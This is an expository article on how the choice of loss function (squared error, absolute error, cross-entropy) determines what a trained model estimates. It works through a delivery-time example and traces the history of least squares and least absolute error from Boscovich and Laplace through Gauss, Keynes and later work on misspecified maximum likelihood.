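# What a model trained by maximum likelihood learns: conditional means, medians and class probabilities

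## What it means for a trained model to estimate something

In supervised learning, a program fits a function to examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as the details of a restaurant order, with a target y, such as the minutes until the food arrives. Training adjusts the function's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the function's output f fits the target. The loss largely determines what the function comes to estimate. Squared error, (y − f)², leads to the conditional mean, which is the average target among cases with the same input. Absolute error, |y − f|, leads to the conditional median, the middle target among those cases. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting cases into classes, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the class that occurred. It leads to the class probabilities, the share of those cases that belongs to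 each class. Real training only approximates these quantities, with varying accuracy.

### One order, four answers

Suppose a delivery firm has long records of orders from the same restaurant, over the same distance, at the same hour of the evening. Of these orders, 40% arrive after 10 minutes, 30% after 20, 20% after 30 and 10% after 120. These times and shares are the conditional distribution of the delivery time, written p(y|x), which is the distribution of the target Y among cases that share the input x. A customer places such an order and asks how long it will take.

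The mode, meaning the most probable value, is 10 minutes. The median is 20 minutes, because at least half of the deliveries take that long or less and at least half take that long or more. The mean, which weights each time by its probability, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 28 minutes. A customer who has to leave in 25 minutes would rather know the probability that the food comes too late, which is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

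All four answers are correct. They differ because they serve different purposes, and a purpose can be written as a loss function. The table gives the expected loss of each answer, in minutes, under three loss functions.

| Reply | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of not being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (mode) | 1,320 | 18.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 minutes (median) | 1,060 | 16.0 | 0.7 |
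| 28 minutes (mean) | 996 | 19.2 | 1.0 |

Each reply scores best in one column. The mean has the lowest expected squared error of any number, even though no delivery takes 28 minutes. It is also the figure a manager needs for scheduling couriers, because 1,000 such orders will take about 28,000 minutes in total. The textbook chapter *Supervised Learning* (artint.info) states that, for any finite list of values, a mode minimises the number of wrong predictions, the mean minimises the sum of squared errors, and any median minimises the sum of absolute errors.

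For the customer with 25 minutes to spare, the target is a yes-or-no event and the forecast is a probability. The average cross-entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.611 for a forecaster who states 0.3, 0.693 for one who states 0.5, and 0.765 for one who states 0.1.

People often ask for a forecast without saying what it is for. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that forecasters of profits or growth are asked for their "best prediction" with no definition of "best", so some may report means and others medians or modes. Gneiting concludes that whoever wants a forecast should either announce the loss beforehand or name the feature of the distribution they want. *Metrics and scoring*, in the user guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, similarly recommends choosing the mean, the median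 or some other feature first, and then a loss that matches it.

The conditional distribution also depends on which information the input x includes. Suppose the 120-minute deliveries were the ones made on nights when a bridge was closed. If x includes the state of the bridge, the mean is 120 minutes on closed nights and about 17.8 on open ones. If x leaves the bridge out, the mean is 28 minutes on every night. This 28 describes the group of orders with the same x rather than any particular order.

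### Which noise model, and which minimiser

Textbooks usually justify the three losses through probability. A noise model is an assumed form for p(y|x), for instance that delivery times follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the model's output. Under that assumption, squared error is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood, which maximum likelihood minimises. Absolute error is the equivalent for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood when the class is treated as a random draw with the probabilities the model outputs. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, even calls the choice of a loss "equivalent to assuming a specific probability distribution for your data".

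That confuses the question of what noise distribution would make a given loss a negative log-likelihood with the question of which function has the lowest expected loss on the actual data. The delivery times are far from Gaussian (they take four separate values, with a long tail on one side), yet 28 minimises the expected squared error, and the calculation did not assume a Gaussian. *The conditional-mean barrier* (Chen, 2026) gives the general result that the conditional mean minimises expected squared error for any target with a finite mean square, without assuming linearity, Gaussian noise or additive noise. Berzal's own derivation of the conditional mean doesn't use the Gaussian either, so "equivalent" is too strong a word for what training with squared error requires.

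Different noise models can have the same target. The scikit-learn guide lists squared error, Poisson deviance and gamma deviance as losses for the mean, and each comes from a different noise model.

A false noise model can still cause errors if someone uses the whole assumed distribution and not just its centre. For example, a Gaussian with the correct mean (28) and variance (996) assigns a probability of about 19% to negative delivery times, which are impossible.

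### From a product of probabilities to a sum of losses

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the data that turned up. Write p_θ(y|x) for the model's version of the conditional distribution, where θ stands for all its adjustable parameters. If the n cases are independent given their inputs, the probability of seeing all the targets is the product of their separate probabilities:

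L(θ) = p_θ(y₁|x₁) × p_θ(y₂|x₂) × … × p_θ(yₙ|xₙ)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Since the logarithm always increases with its argument, the θ that maximises L also maximises log L. A change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL(θ) = −log p_θ(y₁|x₁) − log p_θ(y₂|x₂) − … − log p_θ(yₙ|xₙ)

Each term involves only one case, so it is a loss for that case, and maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the total. (For a continuous target, a probability density replaces the probability.) As Berzal points out, using the NLL also avoids underflow, in which the computer rounds a product of many small numbers to zero. For 1,000 deliveries of the kind above, even the true distribution gives a likelihood of around 10⁻⁵⁵⁶, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold, while the NLL is about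 1,280.

The independence assumption matters here. If one traffic jam delays ten orders, the simple product wrongly counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

On a small sample, a wrong model can have a higher likelihood than the correct one. Suppose the firm has seen three deliveries, of 10, 20 and 120 minutes. A model with the true shares gives them a likelihood of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012 and an NLL of 0.92 + 1.20 + 2.30 = 4.42. A crude model that gives each of the four times a probability of 0.25 has a likelihood of about 0.016 and an NLL of 4.16. But over many deliveries, the model with the true shares has the lower average NLL, at 1.28 per delivery compared with 1.39 for the crude model.

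Those long-run averages are examples of population risk, the expected loss over the true distribution of inputs and targets:

R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Here ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over cases drawn from the process that produced the training data. The population minimiser, often called the Bayes predictor, is the function with the lowest population risk of all functions of x. Training cannot use the population risk R directly, so it uses the average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk. *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, explains that by the law of large numbers, the empirical risk of any fixed rule approaches its population risk as the sample grows. Training, however, compares many functions and keeps one that does well on the sample, so some of that function's apparent success may be luck, as it was for the crude model.

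### Why each input is a separate problem

Minimising R(f) over all functions sounds like a hard search, but it splits into small problems that have nothing to do with one another. The law of total expectation lets one average over targets first, holding the input fixed, and over inputs afterwards:

R(f) = E[ E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | X] ]

Suppose a firm has two kinds of order. Kind A makes up 70% of orders and has the distribution above. Kind B takes 15 or 25 minutes with equal probability. The population risk is then 0.7 times the expected loss on A plus 0.3 times the expected loss on B. The first term depends only on the prediction f(A) and the second only on f(B). If f may be any function, the two predictions can be chosen separately, so the best f uses the best single number for each kind. Under squared error, these are 28 for A and 20 for B. The weights 0.7 and 0.3 affect how much each kind's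 errors add to the risk, but they don't change the best predictions.

In general the population minimiser is

f*(x) = the value a that minimises E[ℓ(Y, a) | X = x]

and the proof in the Carnegie Mellon notes takes a few lines. Let g be any other function. At each x, the expected loss of g(x) is at least that of f*(x), because f*(x) is by definition the best value there. The difference R(g) − R(f*) is an average of these differences over x, and an average of numbers that are never negative is not negative. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, takes the same step for a yes-or-no prediction: at each x, compare the expected losses of the two replies and give the cheaper one.

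So we can find out what a loss estimates by studying one conditional distribution at a time, as we did with the table of replies for a single kind of order. The argument also applies to models that output a whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review a theorem for strictly proper losses, which are losses whose expected value is lowest only for the true distribution. With such a loss, the population risk is lowest exactly when the model's distribution matches the true p(y|x) at almost every input. The logarithmic loss behind maximum likelihood is strictly proper.

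"Almost every" excludes inputs that never occur. These carry no weight in the average, so the population risk is the same whatever the function predicts for them. If the firm has never taken an order of kind C, the function can predict 5 minutes or 500 for one and still have the lowest possible risk.

### Three conditions for reaching the minimiser

The statement that a model "learns the conditional mean" assumes that there is enough data, the model is flexible enough, and the optimisation succeeds. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the theory by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines an error for each condition. Statistical error is the largest gap between empirical and population risk over all functions in the model class. Approximation error is the difference in population risk between the best function the model can represent and the population minimiser. Optimisation error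 is the difference between the trained model's empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk in the model class. The expected excess risk of the trained model is at most the approximation error, plus the expected optimisation error, plus twice the expected statistical error. For squared error, the excess risk equals the mean squared distance between the model's output and the conditional mean, so the same bound applies to that distance.

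The delivery firm can run into all of these. With only twenty orders of kind A on record, there is a 12% chance that none of them took two hours, in which case the sample mean would be near 18 minutes instead of 28. More data fixes this, but it does not help a model that can output only one number for both kinds of order. Under squared error, such a model settles at 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 20 = 25.6 minutes, which is the wrong mean for both kinds.

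Optimisation is harder to picture in such a small case, and it has given theorists the most trouble. The empirical risk of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so an algorithm can stop at a point where no small step lowers the risk, even though better settings exist elsewhere. Jiao and colleagues observe that many analyses assume exact minimisation on the training data. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a tutorial, credits Bottou and Bousquet with adding an optimisation term to the two older terms, approximation and estimation error. They argued that when computing power is limited, a rough minimisation over all the data can give lower excess risk than a precise one over part of it.

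When all three errors are small, the fit is very close to its target. Chen built a case in which the right answer is known: for each x between −1 and 1, a fair coin decides whether y lies above or below the curve sin(2πx), at a distance of 0.5 + 0.3 cos(2πx). The noise takes only two values at each input, so it is far from a bell curve. Chen fitted polynomials by least squares to 800 samples. A polynomial of degree 2 was not flexible enough to follow the curve. One of degree 9 followed it closely, running between the two branches where no data lie, and its mean squared error on fresh cases was 0.302, compared with 0.295 for the conditional mean itself. This test is easy because it has a single input and the least-squares problem has an exact solution, which leaves little room for optimisation error. Chen raised the degree to 30, but the share of variance explained levelled off near its ceiling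 of 0.63, because the rest of the variation comes from the coin flip, which cannot be predicted from x.

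## 1757 to 1911: squared error and the mean, absolute error and the median

Both losses are older than maximum likelihood as a general method. Eighteenth-century surveyors and astronomers often had more measurements than unknowns, and because every measurement contained error, no set of values fit them all. They needed a rule for choosing a compromise. Roger Boscovich proposed least absolute error in 1757 and Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed least squares in 1805, but neither derived his rule from probability. The noise model for absolute error came from Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774, and the one for squared error came from Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1809.

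### Boscovich's line through five arcs

Boscovich was a Jesuit mathematician from Ragusa, now Dubrovnik. Between 1750 and 1752 he and the English Jesuit Christopher Maire measured an arc of the meridian near Rome, which provided evidence about the shape of the Earth. If the Earth is flattened at the poles, a degree of latitude gets longer towards them, and its length is close to a + b sin²(latitude), where a is its length at the equator and b is the extra length at the pole. Boscovich had five measured degrees from different latitudes, so he had five equations for two unknowns.

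Each pair of arcs determines a value of b, giving ten values in all. Pulskamp (2010), in *Boscovich's Example*, takes figures from a French translation, and with these figures the ten values range from −349 to 1,326 toises (a toise is a little under two metres). Farebrother, in *Boscovich, Rogerius Josephus*, says that in 1755 Boscovich averaged all ten, then dropped two and averaged the rest. By 1757 Boscovich had adopted the principle that the errors should sum to zero and the sum of their absolute values should be as small as possible.

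The first condition forces the line through the point whose coordinates are the averages of the x's and the y's, where x is the squared sine of the latitude and y the length of the degree. Only the slope b is then left to choose. The absolute error of arc i is

|(yᵢ − ȳ) − b(xᵢ − x̄)| = |xᵢ − x̄| × |rᵢ − b|

where rᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ)/(xᵢ − x̄) is the slope of the line from the average point to arc i. The task is therefore to find the b with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the five slopes, and the weights are the |xᵢ − x̄|.

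| Place | Squared sine of latitude | Length of a degree (toises) | Slope rᵢ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapland | 0.8386 | 57,422 | 917 | 0.403 |
| Quito | 0 | 56,751 | 692 | 0.436 |
| Paris | 0.5762 | 57,074 | 152 | 0.141 |
| Cape of Good Hope | 0.2987 | 57,037 | 114 | 0.137 |
| Rome | 0.4648 | 56,979 | −2,526 | 0.029 |

Raising b by a small amount increases the distance to every slope below b and reduces the distance to every slope above it. The sum is lowest where the weights on the two sides balance. The weights total 1.145, half of which is 0.573. Counting down from the top, Lapland contributes 0.403, and Quito takes the running total to 0.839, past the halfway mark. The best b is Quito's slope, 692, which statisticians call the weighted median of the five slopes. Pulskamp found the same 692 by computer, with a total absolute error of 339 toises and a flattening of 1/245. (The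 modern figure for the flattening is about 1/298.)

The two historians disagree about how far Boscovich got. Pulskamp says that Boscovich thought the calculation impossible and did not complete it. The fitted line in the French translation has a slope of 800 and passes exactly through Quito and Lapland, so its errors do not sum to zero. Farebrother says that Boscovich published results in 1757 and explained the method in 1760, in his notes to a Latin poem by Benedikt Stay. In that method, a line rotates about the average point, meets the five arcs in order of slope and stops when the running total of weights reaches half their sum. This procedure finds the minimum, so Farebrother's account at least describes a method that works.

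The slope of 800 gives a smaller total absolute error, 328, because the errors are not required to sum to zero. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, while the median minimizes the sum of absolute deviations. The economist Francis Edgeworth called the combination of these two conditions a "remarkable hybrid", and *On Boscovich's Estimator* (1985) confirms that description with a large-sample analysis.

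### Laplace's two means

Laplace approached the problem through inverse probability, which is reasoning from observed effects back to their unknown causes. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800. In one of the memoir's problems, the cause is the true time of an astronomical event and the effects are three observations of it.

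Laplace needed a curve φ that gives the probability of an error of each size. Gill, in *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens"*, lists Laplace's three conditions: the curve is symmetric, it falls towards zero for very large errors, and the area under it is one. If the true instant were v, the probability of the observations would be proportional to φ(a − v)φ(b − v)φ(c − v), where a, b and c are the observed times. Laplace treated all instants as equally probable beforehand, so this product, rescaled to have area one, gives the probability of each possible v after the observations. This is now called the posterior distribution.

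He then asked which single instant an astronomer should report, and gave two answers. One is the instant that the truth is as likely to precede as to follow, the *milieu de probabilité*. The other is the instant with the smallest expected absolute error, the *milieu d'erreur* or *milieu astronomique*, which he thought astronomers ought to prefer. He proved that they are the same instant. In modern notation, let h be the posterior density, H(v) the posterior probability that the truth lies before v, and M(v) the expected absolute error of reporting v:

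M(v) = ∫ |t − v| h(t) dt

If the astronomer reports a slightly later instant, the error grows by that amount in the cases where the truth lies earlier, and shrinks by that amount where it lies later. So

M′(v) = H(v) − (1 − H(v)) = 2H(v) − 1

which is negative while H(v) is below one half and positive once H(v) is above it. The expected error is smallest where H(v) = 1/2, and that is the definition of the first mean. The balancing is the same as in Boscovich's problem, with probabilities in place of the weights.

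To get numbers, Laplace had to choose φ. As the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Pierre Simon Marquis De Laplace* (2008) reports, he supposed that successive small drops in the curve stand in the same ratio as the heights of the curve at those points. That makes the slope proportional to the height, so the curve is an exponential on each side, and the unit area fixes its constant:

φ(x) = (m/2) e^(−m|x|)

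This is the Laplace noise model. Laplace wanted to persuade astronomers that their usual arithmetic average was a mistake, but he admitted that his own method was hard to use. When he also treated m as unknown, he got an equation of the fifteenth degree.

Suppose three observers time an event at 0, 1 and 4 seconds past the hour, and m is 1 per second. The arithmetic average is 1.67 seconds. Laplace's mean, the halfway point of the posterior distribution, is about 1.11 seconds. The posterior peaks at exactly 1 second, the middle observation, because the product of the three exponentials is largest where the sum of absolute distances is smallest. Keynes (1911) points out in *The Principal Averages and the Laws of Error which Lead to Them* that Laplace overlooked this. Had Laplace looked for the most probable value, he would have found the ordinary median without the laborious calculation.

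Laplace's theorem concerns uncertainty about one fixed quantity, whereas a regression model trained with absolute error estimates the median of the conditional distribution p(y|x), which describes how targets vary between cases. A thousand independent timings of the same event would make Laplace's posterior very narrow, but a thousand more deliveries would not change the spread of delivery times. The proof still applies to p(y|x) because it holds for any distribution with a finite mean absolute value.

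### Legendre and the convenience of squares

Legendre published least squares in 1805 in a work on the orbits of comets. The Dutch periodical De Hollandse Cirkel (2000) remarks that he gave no clear motivation for squaring, but that he saw its practical value: the method used all the observations, had an objective criterion and led to linear equations that could be solved. For a line with errors eᵢ = yᵢ − a − bxᵢ, setting the derivatives of the sum of squares to zero gives

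Σ eᵢ = 0 and Σ xᵢeᵢ = 0

Both equations are linear in a and b. The first is Boscovich's zero-sum condition, which now follows from the criterion. On Boscovich's five arcs, the solution has a slope of 723, compared with 692 for his own rule. With absolute errors, each term of the derivative contains only the sign of an error, so ordinary algebra can't solve for a and b, and the search has to go through the data in order, as Boscovich's rotating line does. Legendre's own arcs covered only about 10 degrees and gave a flattening of the Earth of 1/148, which he recognised as too large. He repeated the calculation with the flattening held at the accepted value.

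Legendre gave an informal reason for using squares, which was that they keep extreme errors from dominating. This is correct in the sense he meant, because an error of 100 adds a hundred times as much to the sum of squares as an error of 10, so minimizing the sum works against leaving any single error very large. But it does so by pulling the fit towards outlying observations. If the 120-minute deliveries in the earlier example took 240 minutes instead, the mean would rise from 28 to 40 minutes, while the median would stay at 20.

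### Gauss in 1809: from the Gaussian to least squares, and back

Gauss supplied the probabilistic argument in 1809, in a book on the motion of planets and comets. Daniel Bernoulli had already maximised a likelihood in 1778, multiplying together the densities of separate observations and choosing the value that made the product largest. Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, finds no reasoned defence of the idea in any of these early attempts and considers Gauss's treatment the most cogent philosophically. Gauss used Laplace's framework, in which all values of the unknowns are equally probable beforehand, but chose the peak of the posterior distribution instead of its median. With equal prior probabilities, this peak is also the peak of the likelihood.

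The first half of his argument is short. If independent errors have the density

φ(e) = (h/√π) e^(−h²e²)

where h measures the precision of the observations, the product over n observations is

(h/√π)ⁿ × e^(−h²(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²))

and it is largest when the sum of squared errors is smallest. This does not require a straight line. The errors can be the differences between observations and any function of the unknowns, such as the position of a comet given its orbit, and the same algebra covers a neural network and its parameters.

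Gauss argued for this error density by starting from a practice astronomers already trusted. When they measured one quantity several times with equal care, they took the arithmetic average as its most probable value. Gauss found that only the density above makes the average the most probable value.

Suppose n − 1 of the n observations agree and one differs. If the average is μ, the odd observation has an error of (n − 1)N, for some N, and each of the others has an error of −N. For the likelihood to peak at μ, the derivative of its logarithm must be zero there:

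φ′((n − 1)N)/φ((n − 1)N) + (n − 1) × φ′(−N)/φ(−N) = 0

Now define g(e) = φ′(e)/(e φ(e)). Dividing the equation by (n − 1)N turns it into

g((n − 1)N) = g(−N)

Taking n = 3, 4, 5 and so on gives g(−N) = g(2N) = g(3N) = g(4N) and so on, for every N. A continuous function can satisfy all these equalities only if it is constant. If the constant is −k, then φ′(e) = −k e φ(e), whose solution is the Gaussian, φ(e) = A e^(−ke²/2). An integral that Laplace had worked out in 1774 gives the value of A that makes the total probability one.

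### The charge of circularity

Many historians have objected to this reasoning. Stephen Stigler, in a 1986 history of statistics, called it "essentially both circular and non sequitur", and Prakash Gorroochurn also called it circular in 2016. To justify least squares, Gauss starts from the arithmetic average, which is itself the least-squares answer for a single unknown. He derives the Gaussian from the average, and then derives least squares from the Gaussian.

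According to a 2022 defence of Gauss, the proof is correct but narrow. It covers a model with one unknown constant, uses only samples whose observations take two distinct values, and assumes that the average is the best estimate. Under those conditions, the errors must be Gaussian. On this account, Gauss also knew the proof's limits and cared more about justifying least squares than promoting the Gaussian.

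The use of two-valued samples is the least important of these limits. If the average must be the most probable value for every possible sample, it must be so for two-valued samples, and those alone force the density to be Gaussian. The main weakness is the starting point. Astronomers' trust in the average shows that it worked well enough, but not that their errors had one exact distribution. The argument is not quite circular, since it starts with one unknown and ends with a method for any number of them. Gauss himself wrote that least squares should count as an axiom with the same authority as the rule of taking the average. On that reading, anyone who accepts the rule for one unknown, and who thinks that errors are independent with a common density, should accept least squares for several unknowns.

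### The 1823 justification

In 1823 Gauss gave a different argument for least squares, without assuming a particular density for the errors. He assumed that the errors average zero, have the same variance and are uncorrelated, and he considered only estimates that are weighted sums of the observations and are correct on average. Among these, the least-squares estimate has the smallest variance. Statisticians now call this the Gauss–Markov theorem.

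The case of a single unknown shows why it holds. An estimate w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ is correct on average only if the weights sum to one. If each error has variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and

Σ wᵢ² = 1/n + Σ (wᵢ − 1/n)²

The last sum is zero only when every weight is 1/n, which gives the arithmetic average.

Gauss's 1823 theorem compares least squares only with other weighted sums of the observations. It does not cover the sample median, which is not a weighted sum because the observation it picks depends on the data. In large samples, the median's variance is about half that of the average with Laplace noise, and about 1.57 times that of the average with Gaussian noise. So the theorem supports least squares under many error laws, but under some of them an estimate that is not a weighted sum has lower variance.

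In 1839 Gauss wrote to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel that he considered this second justification more fundamental than the search for the most probable value, for a reason he had not mentioned publicly.

In a paper read in April 1810, Laplace showed that the average of many independent errors is close to Gaussian under very general conditions. After obtaining Gauss's book, he wrote a supplement that used this result to justify least squares for large samples without assuming that the individual errors were Gaussian. In his later treatise, *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, he still chose the value that halves the area under the probability curve, as he had in 1774. By then the choice made no practical difference, because the peak of a Gaussian curve also halves its area.

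### Keynes: which error laws lead to which average

In 1911 John Maynard Keynes examined whether only the Gaussian leads to the average, as the 1809 argument seems to show. Like Gauss, he assumed independent errors and equal prior probabilities, but he let the probability of a measurement depend on the true value as well as on the size of the error.

Write p(y|μ) for the probability of measuring y when the true value is μ. The most probable μ makes the derivatives of log p(yᵢ|μ) sum to zero. If this condition is to give the arithmetic average for any data, each derivative has to be (μ − yᵢ) times a factor that may depend on μ but not on yᵢ. Keynes wrote the factor as φ″(μ), where φ is now an arbitrary function and no longer an error curve, and integrated:

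log p(y|μ) = φ′(μ)(μ − y) − φ(μ) + ψ(y)

Here ψ is any function of the measurement that makes the probabilities sum to one, with its constant absorbed. Differentiating with respect to μ gives φ″(μ)(μ − y), so the formula is right. Setting φ(μ) = −μ²/(2σ²) gives the Gaussian distribution, φ(μ) = μ − μ log μ gives the Poisson, a common model for counts, and φ(μ) = k log μ gives a gamma with a fixed shape k. This explains why the losses for the mean in scikit-learn's guide come from several noise models.

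Keynes then added the condition that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely, and concluded that only the Gaussian satisfies it. His proof assumes more than this condition, because it writes the law as a function of the error alone, which also requires the errors to have the same spread at every true value. His conclusion is still correct. For laws of Keynes's form, the third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness, is the rate at which the variance changes with −φ′(μ). A symmetric law has a third central moment of zero, so its variance cannot change with μ, and the Gaussian is the only law of this form with a constant variance.

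Keynes used the fact that the median minimises the sum of absolute differences from the measurements. The derivative of log p(y|μ) must then depend on the measurement only through the sign of μ − y. The simplest law of this kind is the one Laplace found in 1774, p = A e^(−k²|y − μ|), which is as simple and symmetric as the Gaussian. Other laws also give the median. For example, if the logarithms of the measurements have Laplace errors, the most probable value is still the middle measurement, because taking logarithms preserves their order.

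Suppose three measurements of a quantity are 10, 20 and 120. The most probable value is the mean, 50, if the errors are Gaussian, and the median, 20, if they follow Laplace's law. If the logarithms have Gaussian errors, the most probable value is the geometric mean, about 28.8. Donald McAlister studied this last law in 1879. Keynes thought the Gaussian was popular mainly because it was mathematically convenient, but he also judged it a good first approximation for more kinds of data than any other single law.

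### The two losses in modern notation

In a regression model the output f(x) takes the place of the single unknown μ. The Gaussian noise model centred on f(x), with standard deviation σ, is

p(y|x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − f(x))²/(2σ²))

and minus its logarithm is

NLL = (y − f(x))²/(2σ²) + log σ + ½ log(2π)

The Laplace noise model, with scale b, is

p(y|x) = 1/(2b) × exp(−|y − f(x)|/b)

and gives

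NLL = |y − f(x)|/b + log(2b)

If σ is fixed, the last two terms of the Gaussian NLL are constants, and every squared error has the same positive factor, 1/(2σ²). Neither changes which f has the lowest total, so training can use the plain squared error. Gauss made this point in 1816, when he wrote that nobody needs to know h to apply least squares. The same holds for the absolute error when b is fixed. In modern practice, the choice of σ does affect the result if the loss also contains a penalty on large parameters, because 1/(2σ²) then sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty.

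Maximum likelihood can also estimate the scale. If S is the sum of squared errors over n cases, the total Gaussian NLL depends on σ through S/(2σ²) + n log σ. Its derivative, −S/σ³ + n/σ, is zero at σ² = S/n, the mean squared error. *Gauss on Precision of Observations*, a translation of the 1816 paper, contains the same result as h = √(n/(2S)), where h = 1/(σ√2). For the Laplace model, the same method gives the mean absolute error as the estimate of b. Fitting one common scale leaves the best f unchanged, because at the best σ the NLL is (n/2) log(S/n) plus a constant, which is lowest where S is lowest. If the scale can vary with x, the best f can change, because cases with a large scale then count for less.

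### Why the minimisers are the mean and the median

The two proofs need no noise model. Each input is a separate problem, so it is enough to consider one conditional distribution and one predicted number a.

For squared error, let μ be the conditional mean and write Y − a as (Y − μ) + (μ − a). Squaring and averaging gives

E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2(μ − a)E[Y − μ] + (μ − a)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from the mean average zero. Therefore

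expected squared error = variance + (μ − a)²

The variance does not depend on a, and the second term is zero only at a = μ, so the mean is the only minimiser, provided that the variance is finite. For the delivery times, the least expected squared error is the variance, 996, at the mean of 28 minutes. Adding the squared distance from the mean gives the other squared errors in the earlier table, 996 + 8² = 1,060 at 20 minutes and 996 + 18² = 1,320 at 10 minutes.

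For absolute error, let m be a median, so that at least half the probability lies at or below m and at least half at or above it. Compare m with a larger prediction a. When Y is at or below m, the larger prediction is worse by exactly a − m. When Y is above m, it is better by at most a − m. Hence

E|Y − a| − E|Y − m| ≥ (a − m) × [P(Y ≤ m) − P(Y > m)]

and the bracket is not negative, because P(Y ≤ m) is at least one half. The same argument in mirror image covers predictions below m. No prediction beats a median, although several may tie. The orders of kind B, which take 15 or 25 minutes with equal probability, have an expected absolute error of 5 minutes for every prediction from 15 to 25. A model trained on them with absolute error could settle anywhere in that range, while squared error would take it to 20.

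For orders of kind A, predicting the median of 20 minutes gives an expected absolute error of 16 minutes. For any prediction between 20 and 30 minutes, 70% of deliveries take no longer than predicted and 30% take longer. Each minute added to the prediction in that range therefore adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 minutes to the expected error, so a prediction of 28 minutes has an expected error of 16 + 8 × 0.4 = 19.2 minutes.

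With unlimited data, the Gaussian model converges to f = 28 and σ = √996 ≈ 31.6, and the Laplace model converges to f = 20 and b = 16. Their average NLLs are 4.87 and 4.47, so the Laplace model fits better, although neither matches the true distribution. Gauss described precision by the "probable error", the distance within which half of all errors should fall. For a Gaussian, this is 0.6745σ, or 21.3 minutes for the deliveries, but 90% of them arrive within that distance of the mean. The Laplace model puts half of the deliveries within 11.1 minutes of the median, but the true share is also 90%.

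## 1922 to 1984: what maximum likelihood estimates when the noise assumption is wrong

The Gaussian and Laplace models in the last comparison were both false, but fitting each one still gave a definite answer. The theory of maximum likelihood did not at first cover this case. When Fisher (1922) put the method into general form, he separated specification from estimation. Specification is choosing a mathematical form for the distribution behind the sample, and estimation is finding values for its parameters. He defined the optimum value of a parameter as the one with the greatest likelihood. The classical results about this value assume that the specification is right, meaning that the chosen family includes the distribution that produced the data.

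In many applications, perhaps most, nobody can be confident of that. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still converges when the assumed family of distributions is wrong, and whether the limit has any meaning. He credited Berk and Peter Huber with raising the question independently before him. Berk had treated it in a Bayesian setting. Huber, in 1967, extended a proof by Abraham Wald and gave very general conditions under which the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even though the family is wrong.

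### The closest member of the family

The limit is easiest to describe with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how much worse one distribution predicts than another. If Y comes from the true distribution p, then

KL(p‖q) = E[log p(Y) − log q(Y)]

This is the extra NLL per case that a forecaster pays for using q. For the crude model that gave the four delivery times equal shares, it is 0.106. The divergence can never be negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

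−KL(p‖q) = E[log(q(Y)/p(Y))] ≤ E[q(Y)/p(Y)] − 1 ≤ 0

and equality requires q = p.

Now put a model p_θ in place of q and rearrange the definition:

E[−log p_θ(Y)] = E[−log p(Y)] + KL(p‖p_θ)

The left side is the expected NLL, which the average NLL on the sample approaches as the data grow. The first term on the right does not contain θ. So the value θ* that minimises the expected NLL is also the value that brings the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) call the resulting distribution the KL projection of the truth onto the family, and econometricians call θ* the pseudo-true value. In regression the same identity holds at every input, and training minimises the divergence averaged over inputs. (A continuous density fitted to four separate delivery times has an infinite divergence from them, but the expected NLL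 still has a minimum, and the estimate goes there.)

The sample average can approach the expected NLL at each fixed θ without their minimisers being close, so this argument needs the two to be close at all θ at once. *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault, 2017) traces this now-standard fix to Jennrich and Malinvaud, who worked independently around 1970. If the sample average is within ε of the expected NLL for all θ, the expected NLL of the fitted θ exceeds the minimum by at most 2ε, because the fitted θ does at least as well as θ* on the sample. If the expected NLL also has a single, well-separated minimum, the fitted θ must be near it for small ε.

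*Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (White, 1989) later applied a statistical perspective to training networks. A network's loss has no unique minimum, because exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A convergence claim therefore has to be about the function the network computes.

The closest member of a family may still describe the data badly. The best Gaussian for the delivery times, for example, gives some probability to negative times. White warned that the limit may or may not contain the true value of the quantity the analyst wants. Here the fitted Gaussian still has the correct mean, 28, which raises the question of which likelihoods guarantee a correct mean.

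### The likelihoods that recover a mean

Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon (1984), in *Pseudo maximum likelihood methods*, answered it. In pseudo-maximum likelihood, the analyst maximises a likelihood without claiming that its noise model is true. Index the noise model by its own mean m, and suppose that the regression function is flexible enough to equal the true conditional mean for some setting of its parameters. Then maximum likelihood recovers that conditional mean, whatever the true noise, if the density of a target u has the form

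exp{A(m) + B(u) + C(m)u}

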